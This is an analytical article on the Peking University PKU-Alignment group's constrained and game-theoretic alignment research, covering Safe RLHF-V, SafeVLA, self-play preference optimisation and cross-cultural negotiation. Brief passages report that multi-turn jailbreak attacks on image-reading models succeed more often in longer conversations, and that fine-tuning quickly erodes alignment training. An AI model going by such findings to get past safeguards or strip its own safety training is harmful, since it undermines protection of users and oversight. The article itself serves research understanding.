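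One successor, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), keeps the same constraint. It freezes the model's parameters and balances reward against cost while the model writes its answer.

### The alignment survey

In October 2023, the same month as the Safe RLHF paper, the group released *AI Alignment*, a much broader survey with Jiaming Ji as first author. The survey proposes four aims for alignment, abbreviated as RICE. An aligned system should work reliably in unfamiliar conditions (robustness), people should be able to understand it (interpretability) and to direct and correct it (controllability), and it should respect human values (ethicality).

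The survey divides alignment work into two halves. "Forward alignment" is training, which includes learning from feedback and learning to behave well in situations unlike the training data. "Backward alignment" is checking, which covers evidence that a system is aligned and the rules for governing it. The results of checking then guide the next round of training.

Beaver's development, with its rounds of training and red-teaming, fits this loop well. The loop is analogous to the robot work, where the algorithm measures cost and then adjusts λ, but it did not necessarily come from there. Repeated rounds of feedback were already common in language-model research, and Meta had used them for Llama 2.

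Much of the survey has no counterpart in the group's robot research. A constrained Markov decision process can represent a limit on harm, but it doesn't show how to interpret a neural network or govern an AI company. *AI Alignment* covers nearly all the field's major research agendas, so most of its content necessarily came from other people. The group chose the survey's four aims, known as RICE, itself, and others have used them. For example, *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values* (2024) uses RICE in arguing that AI systems should understand the effects of their actions.

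### What Yang says about control and safety

Yang connected robot control with language models more directly in a lecture for the EVOL Seminar Series. The series began in 2024, after Safe RLHF, so the lecture can only be a retrospective account of Safe RLHF's origins.

The lecture opens with a quotation from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In 1960, Wiener warned that people who start a machine they can't easily stop should first be certain that its goal is the one they want. The quotation alone is weak evidence that Yang sees alignment as a descendant of control theory, or that the group's ideas came from there, because the passage is popular among alignment researchers. An essay on value alignment published by BBVA OpenMind, for example, also uses it.

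Yang describes three levels of constraint in robot safety and places learning-based methods, which usually lack strict guarantees, at the "soft" level. TU Berlin's teaching slides, *Safe Learning*, give the same three levels and cite a robotics survey by Lukas Brunke and colleagues. Yang may have taken his levels from that survey, though the match is the only evidence.

For a chatbot, a hard constraint would forbid every harmful answer. A chance constraint would require, for example, that at least 99 per cent of answers be harmless. The chatbot with five harmful answers in 100 would fail that requirement. A soft constraint would permit harmful answers but penalise them.

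Safe RLHF is soft by this standard. It limits only an average, so it is softer than the version in the TU Berlin slides, which applies the limit at every step. RePO is closer to that version because it penalises each harmful answer separately. HC-RLHF is not a chance constraint in this sense because its probability is that the average is within the limit, not that a given answer is harmless. Yang's comment on robots suggests that he would not expect a strict guarantee from Safe RLHF either, but applying the comment to chatbots is an inference.

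He has also questioned whether training on human feedback is enough. In the abstract of a November 2024 talk, HKUST's *Safe and Value Alignment Towards Large AI Models* (2024), he asks whether RLHF reliably converges and whether alignment makes language models safer at all. Convergence is a traditional concern of reinforcement learning. The abstract names multi-objective optimisation as one way forward but doesn't mention control theory or games.

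According to the biography printed with the abstract, Yang led the alignment work for three language models, including Baichuan 2, whose developers reported no cost limit.

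## Constraints and game theory in the group's work, 2024 to 2026

After Safe RLHF, PKU-Alignment pursued constraints and game theory mostly in separate papers. In 2025 it extended the constrained method to models that read images and to models that control robots. Meanwhile, it used Nash equilibria to handle people's disagreements about what a language model should say. It also did important work that used neither idea.

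### Safe RLHF-V for models that read images

*Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended Safe RLHF to questions that come with pictures. A picture can change what a question means. For example, "How do I put this together?" is harmless next to a photograph of a bookshelf, but not next to one of bomb parts.

The researchers first built a dataset, BeaverTails-V, with about 32,000 prompts in 20 categories of harm. They collected images through the search engine Yandex, and a model wrote eight prompts for each image. As in the group's earlier datasets, each pair of answers has one preference for helpfulness and another for safety. Each answer also gets a safety score from −3 to 3. A bare refusal scores 0 or 1, and a refusal with warnings and an explanation scores 2 or 3.

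The images matter more in this dataset than in earlier ones. The model Qwen2-VL-7B gave unsafe answers to 3.6 per cent of the prompts without the images and 27.6 per cent with them. For the older dataset SPA-VL, the rate rose only from 4.0 to 10.8 per cent.

The cost signal comes from a cost model trained with almost the same loss as in 2023. But GPT-4o seems to have made most of the judgements the model was trained on, since Ji and colleagues defend their labelling by citing evidence that GPT-4o matches human annotators. If so, the cost signal is one step further from human judgement than Beaver's was.

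Harm was also harder to learn than helpfulness. With 5,000 comparisons, the reward model predicted 82.2 per cent of preferences correctly and the cost model 54.5 per cent, little better than guessing. With 30,000, they predicted 86.3 and 80.4 per cent.

#### A cap on the multiplier

Safe RLHF-V keeps the training loop of Safe RLHF and still limits only the average cost, so very cautious answers can offset harmful ones.

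The rule for λ is different. Ji and colleagues found that ordinary updates could make training collapse, so they gave λ a maximum, ν:

new λ = λ + α × (average cost − cost limit), held between 0 and ν

Apart from the maximum, this is the rule from the group's robot software, not the one from the 2023 chatbot.

A cap on λ makes training steadier, but it can also keep the constraint from being met. The warehouse robot switched to its slow policy only when λ passed 4/3, so with a cap of 1 it would drive fast forever, at twice its cost limit. In the training run that Ji and colleagues describe, λ rose quickly to the cap and stayed there for a while, but then it swung up and down and finally fell to zero. Under this rule, λ falls only when the average cost is below the limit, so the model must have brought its average cost below the limit.

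Ji and colleagues also compared the adjustable λ with fixed weights on Qwen2-VL-7B. Fixed weights worked well only within a narrow range, and extreme values produced gibberish. With the adjustable λ, the model won about 70 per cent of comparisons with the original model on both helpfulness and safety, whatever λ's starting value. These results support the multiplier more clearly than the 2023 experiments did.

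#### Results against single-goal training

The researchers retrained three models and compared each with its original version on five sets of test prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives Safe RLHF-V's win rates, averaged over the five sets.

| Original model | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 67.6% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 70.7% | 72.9% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 66.7% | 67.1% |

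The paper's main reported gains are 34.2 per cent in safety and 34.3 per cent in helpfulness. These seem to be relative to a win rate of 50 per cent, so the win rates themselves would be about 67 per cent.

The baselines included PPO and DPO, each trained on one kind of preference at a time, and three existing methods for image-reading models. Some were much safer than Safe RLHF-V. With LLaVA-1.5 on BeaverTails-V, PPO trained only for safety won 95.7 per cent of the safety comparisons, against 57.9 per cent for Safe RLHF-V. The constrained method's strength was that it improved both helpfulness and safety in all 15 combinations of model and test set. But if GPT-4o supplied the training labels as well as the final judgements, the results may partly reflect the models learning GPT-4o's preferences.

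The group also trained a filter, Beaver-Guard-V, to catch harmful questions and answers. It was right 85 per cent of the time on the group's own test, compared with 64 per cent for Meta's Llama Guard 3. A simpler version without severity levels wrongly flagged 47 per cent of safe examples. That rate would make the filter very annoying to use, though Ji and colleagues call it low.

Later work from the group dealt with longer conversations, which the original Safe RLHF could not handle. Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested 17 image-reading models on *SafeMT*, a benchmark of 10,000 harmful dialogues, and found that attacks were more likely to succeed as conversations grew longer.

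### SafeVLA and the return to robots

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction such as "find a mug" into robot movements. In *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the group trained such a model to stay within cost limits. Jiaming Ji and Juntao Dai co-wrote the paper, which cites Augmented PPO, OmniSafe and Safe RLHF. The formalism had therefore moved from robots to chatbots and back within about two years.

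The robot works in simulated homes, where it has to find an object, pick one up, or do both. The researchers drew on 150,000 generated homes and added five kinds of hazard:

- narrow corners where the robot can get stuck
- obstacles that it has seen but that are now out of view
- fragile objects close to the target
- objects that could easily fall, such as a knife on the edge of a table
- dangerous equipment, such as a lit stove

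#### The cost signal and the training loop

The robot gets its costs directly from the simulator, unlike a chatbot. Each step that breaks a safety rule has a cost of 1. When a violation takes several steps, such as when the robot nudges a shelf and a vase falls off later, only the last step has a cost, so the algorithm must work out which earlier movement caused the violation. Zhang and colleagues leave better ways of identifying the cause to future work.

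Training starts from SPOC, a model that learned by imitating demonstrations, and then alternates as usual between updating the policy and updating the Lagrange multipliers. The formula has a separate multiplier for each constraint, whereas Safe RLHF combined all harms into one cost. Training takes 15 million steps for the two simpler tasks and 25 million for the combined one.

The cost limit is 20 per cent of the cost that FLaRe, an existing method, reached after training for task success alone. For finding objects, FLaRe's cost was about 11.6, so the limit was about 2.3. The 20 per cent figure is a convention, like the limit of 25 in Safety-Gymnasium, but it requires a large reduction in cost. When the researchers tried limits of 10, 20 and 50 per cent, stricter limits led to lower costs, and the strictest may have slightly reduced success.

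#### Results in simulation

The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, then the average safety cost per attempt. "FLaRe with a penalty" subtracts safety costs from the reward at a fixed weight.

| Method | Find | Pick up | Find and pick up |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeVLA | 86.5 / 1.85 | 92.8 / 0.37 | 63.7 / 8.08 |
| FLaRe | 82.2 / 12.36 | 91.2 / 7.08 | 60.5 / 43.36 |
| FLaRe with a penalty | 75.0 / 4.76 | 91.8 / 7.50 | 45.0 / 18.19 |
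| SPOC, the starting model | 43.0 / 13.50 | 86.0 / 10.29 | 14.0 / 13.97 |

SafeVLA had the lowest cost and the highest success rate of these methods on every task. Its total cost over the three tasks was 83.58 per cent lower than FLaRe's. Zhang and colleagues also report a 3.85 per cent relative rise in success rate, or about three percentage points.

The constraint explains only part of this. When the researchers used the same training method in one-room homes without the added hazards, the cost on the object-finding task was 5.01 and the success rate 64.5 per cent, both worse than for FLaRe with a fixed penalty. A multiplier can reduce only the costs that the robot encounters during training, so the choice of training homes mattered at least as much as the algorithm. In the full homes, though, adjustable multipliers achieved a higher success rate than any fixed penalty that met the same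 limit.

SafeVLA was also much safer when unfamiliar instructions and goals made nearly every attempt fail. Its average cost was 2.20, compared with 14.63 for SPOC and 71.68 for FLaRe. Training for success alone had made the robot far more dangerous in these conditions, probably because it kept moving and bumping into things.

#### Where the safety claims go too far

Zhang and colleagues write that SafeVLA eliminated attempts with a cost above 10. That is hard to reconcile with its average cost of 8.08 on the combined task, unless almost every attempt there had a similar cost. The claim probably applies only to an easier task.

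They also argue that the robot's safety became largely independent of its success, because the correlation between cost and success was no longer significant at the 1 per cent level. But the p-value was 0.014, which is significant at the more usual 5 per cent level.

Changing the homes' appearance also raised costs. The researchers changed the colours, lighting and materials separately, then all three together. In each case, the average cost on object-finding tasks was between 2.49 and 3.21, above the training limit of about 2.3. These costs are still far below FLaRe's in ordinary homes, so the robot retained most of what it had learned. However, a policy that meets its limit in training can exceed it when only the colours of a home change.

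Finally, the group ran the object-pickup policy on a real two-armed robot. Zhang and colleagues report that it avoided obstacles as it had in simulation, but they support this with videos rather than failure rates. The robot also used a separate vision system to turn camera images into object positions, which made the task easier than working from raw images.

#### Criticism from other researchers

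*VLSA* (2025) argues that methods like SafeVLA encourage safety during training but can't enforce it while the robot is running. It adds a layer of explicit safety constraints at run time, without retraining the model. Unlike SafeVLA, *SafeDojo* (2026) trains with future costs that a video model predicts.

The most direct challenge is *ShieldVLA* (2026), which argues that Lagrangian training tends to leave some violations or make robots too cautious. It uses a method from control theory to estimate the region in which the robot can operate safely. Inside this region, training increases the reward, and near the edge it teaches the robot to recover. MACPO similarly ignored reward when an agent was over its limit, though it judged this by average cost rather than by the robot's current state. Across five benchmarks, ShieldVLA's costs were 57 per cent lower on average than SafeVLA's, and its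 success rate was 0.13 higher. This suggests that SafeVLA's weakness is not simply the result of a trade-off between safety and task success, since ShieldVLA improved on both.

### New partners and laboratories

The affiliations on these papers show how the group's connections have changed since 2024. Yang and his co-authors still list the Institute for Artificial Intelligence at Peking University first. SafeVLA adds the PKU-PsiBot Joint Lab, and its real-world test used PsiBot's robot hands. Two authors, Borong Zhang and Ji, also list the State Key Laboratory of General Artificial Intelligence.

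Safe RLHF-V was a joint project with the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Sirui Han and Yike Guo, who co-wrote it, each have six papers with Yang listed on his ACL Anthology page. Affiliations suggest that robots remained a major interest for the group after it turned to language models, though they don't show when a partnership began or who paid for it.

### Why cyclic preferences defeat a single score

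The reward model in RLHF gives each answer one score. If answer A scores higher than B, and B higher than C, then A must score higher than C. Groups of people are not always so consistent, even when every person in the group is. Suppose three equally large groups rank three answers as follows:

| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

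Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each answer beats one of the others by two to one and loses to the other by the same margin. To match these majorities, a reward model would need R(A) > R(B) > R(C) > R(A), which is impossible.

A Bradley-Terry model fits best when it gives all three answers the same score. It then predicts that people will split evenly between A and B, but two thirds prefer A. More data would not help, because the error comes from the form of the model. Separate rankings for helpfulness and harm might remove some cycles, since people would have fewer qualities to weigh against each other, but a cycle can still occur within either ranking.

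### Magnetic Preference Optimization

One way to avoid this is to drop the scores and treat alignment as a game. Two policies answer the same prompt, and a preference model estimates the probability that people will prefer the first answer. That probability is the first policy's payoff, and the second policy's payoff is 1 minus it, so one policy can gain only if the other loses.

In the example, a chatbot that always gives answer A loses two thirds of the time to one that always gives C. A chatbot that gives each answer a third of the time is preferred exactly half the time, whatever its opponent does. If both chatbots use this mixture, they are at a Nash equilibrium.

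Other researchers had already proposed this game. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024, with Yang as last author) addressed how to get a single language model to the equilibrium.

#### From cycling to convergence

With mirror descent, a standard method, each policy keeps adjusting to the other. If one favours A, the other moves towards C, the first then moves towards B, and so on. The average of all the policies converges to the equilibrium, but the latest policy can circle it indefinitely. The swings of λ around a cost limit have a similar cause, since λ and the policy also keep adjusting to each other.

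For a language model, averaging is expensive because the developer would have to store and run many old versions. Wang and colleagues therefore wanted "last-iterate convergence", which means that the final policy itself approaches the equilibrium. They used magnetic mirror descent, a 2022 method by Sokota and colleagues. At each step, the new policy maximises

average advantage − α × KL(new policy, magnet) − (1/η) × KL(new policy, current policy)

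The advantage here measures how much more people would like an answer than the policy's usual ones. The last term acts as a soft trust region. The new middle term pulls the policy towards a fixed reference policy, the magnet. This changes the game's equilibrium. The distance to the new equilibrium shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + ηα at every step. With ηα at 0.1, it falls to less than a tenth of its original size in 25 steps.

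However, the new equilibrium is usually the wrong one. If the magnet is a chatbot that nearly always gives answer A and the pull is strong, the solution will still favour A too much. A stronger pull speeds up convergence but moves the solution further from what people prefer.

Wang and colleagues solve this by replacing the magnet with the equilibrium of the altered game each time the policy reaches it, then repeating the process. They prove that each new equilibrium is closer than the last to an equilibrium of the original game, and that the sequence converges to it.

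They describe this as a linear convergence rate, but the rate applies only within each altered game. For the original game, the theorem guarantees convergence as the number of magnets grows without limit, but doesn't specify how many it takes. The theorems also assume that the algorithm can adjust the policy's probabilities directly. In practice, it adjusts a neural network and moves the magnet after a fixed number of steps. The implementations of HATRPO and MACPO departed from their theorems in a similar way.

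#### Tests on safety

In practice the model plays against an earlier copy of itself, which also serves as the magnet. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, a model with two billion parameters, for three rounds on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic. They scored it with the cost models from Safe RLHF, which give safer responses lower scores.

| Model | Cost, PKU-SafeRLHF prompts | Cost, Anthropic prompts |
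|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.37 | 11.33 |
| Round 1 | −3.76 | 4.93 |
| Round 2 | −8.96 | −0.87 |
| Round 3 | −11.38 | −3.86 |
| Without self-play | −4.18 | 6.41 |

GPT-4o preferred the final model's answers 79.5 per cent of the time and the original model's 9.6 per cent of the time. Without self-play, the figures were 30.1 and 15.7 per cent. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 83 questions, but such a large difference is unlikely to be chance. A fixed magnet also did worse than a moving one, as the theory predicts. PPO's clipping did worse than the KL penalty, whereas Schulman and colleagues had found that clipping did better on simulated robots.

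Self-play performed well in these tests, but the results provide little evidence about cyclic preferences. Wang and colleagues chose safety as their main test because it is a single, well-defined quality, and one score should be enough to represent such a quality. They did not measure how often the preferences in their data formed cycles. A stronger test would use questions on which groups of people are known to disagree in ways that form cycles.

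The effect on general ability was small. After four rounds of training on a wider range of prompts, Llama-3-8B's average score on six standard benchmarks rose from 33.16 to 33.95.

Unlike Safe RLHF, this method has no cost limit. It treats safety as a matter of preference, so a harmful answer that most people like would win. It also uses game theory differently from the group's work on robot teams, because its second player exists only to train the first, while the agents in the robot teams were real and had to act together.

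### Negotiating between cultures

The group later applied game theory to agents that represent different people. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) published *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus* at the ACL conference in July 2026. It addresses the tendency of language models to favour the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. When two models that represent different cultures debate, the one for the less dominant culture may drift towards the other's view.

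The June 2025 preprint, *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs*, describes the method in detail. The researchers first trained a model for each of eight countries, using about 150,000 questions and answers they generated from the World Values Survey. If 30 per cent of a country's respondents chose an option, about 30 per cent of the training examples for that question expressed that choice.

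Each negotiation has two sides, and each side starts with a few written guidelines. A side's strategy is a set of weights on its guidelines, such as 60 per cent on respect for sovereignty and 40 per cent on human rights. The value of a guideline is

5 × consistency + 5 × acceptance + 2 × novelty

Consistency is a proposed guideline's similarity to the side's original position, and acceptance is its average similarity to the other side's current guidelines. Novelty is higher when the guideline differs from the side's earlier proposals. Suppose a hard-line guideline scores 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1 on the three measures, and a compromise scores 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3. The overall scores are 6.2 for the hard line and 7.1 for the compromise, so the side adopts the compromise.

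There are far too many possible guidelines to compare them all. The researchers therefore use policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a 2017 method from multi-agent reinforcement learning. It works in three steps:

1. Find the Nash equilibrium weights for the guidelines proposed so far.
2. Let each side write new guidelines and pick the most valuable one against the other side's current weights.
3. Add it if it improves that side's result, and repeat until neither side can improve.

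In one example, models for an English-speaking culture and an African-Islamic culture ended with weights of 0.62 and 0.61 on respecting sovereignty. Human rights remained on the list with less weight.

Other researchers developed PSRO, but this preprint is the group's clearest link between its multi-agent background and language models. Its reference list includes a 2021 paper on zero-sum games that Yang co-wrote.

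#### How fair the consensus is

The preprint compares the method with debate and with "consultancy", in which each model revises its own answer after considering the other culture. The tests covered seven pairs of countries and drew on 457 contentious topics.

The main measure uses perplexity, which is high when a model finds a text surprising. If each side finds the other's final answer less surprising than its first one, the two have moved closer. The method scored 83.9 per cent on this measure, and the two alternatives scored about 39 and 41 per cent. (The printed formula would make a lower score better, so the figures probably show how much of the original gap disappeared.)

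The models also kept 56 per cent of their original positions on ten basic values, a modest advantage over the 50 per cent kept with each alternative. The new method was meant to preserve core principles and compromise on secondary ones, but each side still changed its position on more than four of the ten values.

For the United States and Thailand, the negotiated answers lay roughly midway between the two starting positions, while debate moved the answers towards the American position. Zhang and colleagues present the negotiated answers as a fair compromise and claim theoretical guarantees of fairness. But a Nash equilibrium can be unequal, as it was for the two warehouse robots, which earned 10 and 6. Any fairness comes mainly from the value formula, which credits both sides for being acceptable to each other.

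That formula compares guidelines by the similarity of their sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Its weakness is that two sentences about the same subject can have similar embeddings even if they disagree.

The conference paper adds large-scale studies with people and training on several kinds of language model. It reports that fine-tuning on the negotiations reduced the distance between cultures by up to 95.53 per cent. This is a success if the goal is agreement, but models this close together may no longer represent the people whose survey answers they learned from. The method also handles only two sides at a time, so it can't yet deal with alliances or with a majority that outvotes everyone else.

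The group has also applied game theory to red-teaming language models.

### Aligner and the limits of fine-tuning

Some of the group's alignment work draws little on either multi-agent or safe reinforcement learning. *Aligner* (2024) leaves the original language model unchanged and trains a second model to correct its answers. If a chatbot tells a user how to hide stolen goods, the second model might rewrite the answer to suggest returning them. It can also copy an answer that is already good.

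The training needs no reinforcement learning, and so no λ or cost limit. The second model sees a question with a worse and a better answer, and learns to produce the better one from the other two. *Stream Aligner* (2025), a successor that corrects one sentence at a time, gives the loss as

−log P(better answer, given the question and the worse answer)

Aligner uses ordinary supervised learning, without the constraint from Safe RLHF, but its evaluation keeps the earlier paper's separation of helpfulness and safety. The group told the language model that judged the results to treat the two qualities as separate and to ignore safety when judging helpfulness.

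A more recent example is SafeMCP, which protects AI agents that can acquire new software tools. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), including Ji, Dai and Yang, trained a separate system to predict which tools might lead to harm and to withhold them. They used reinforcement learning, but they mainly worried that an agent might gain too much power, a concern that came from research on advanced AI rather than from the group's robot experiments.

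The group's finding that alignment wears off easily is a more serious problem for constrained training. In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), which appeared at ACL in 2025, Ji, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models that had already been through alignment training. The models' aligned behaviour quickly got worse, and they moved back towards the behaviour they had learned in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. After that, they changed much more slowly. The researchers call this "elasticity", by analogy with a spring that returns to its original shape.

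They explain this by treating a language model as a way of compressing text. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it needs to store that text, so forgetting can be measured as a loss of compression. In their theory, further training changes the compression of each dataset roughly in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. If the pretraining data are 1,000 times larger than the alignment data, the model should therefore lose its alignment far faster than its pretraining. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data.

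The theory depends on an assumption about how the data are distributed, and the researchers did not test elasticity at every stage of training. But the basic result is a problem for any method that aims to make a model safe by fine-tuning it, including Safe RLHF and probably Aligner's corrector. A cost limit applies only while the algorithm is measuring costs and adjusting λ. After the model is released, λ no longer enforces the limit, and someone who fine-tunes the model for another purpose may undo the safety training unintentionally.
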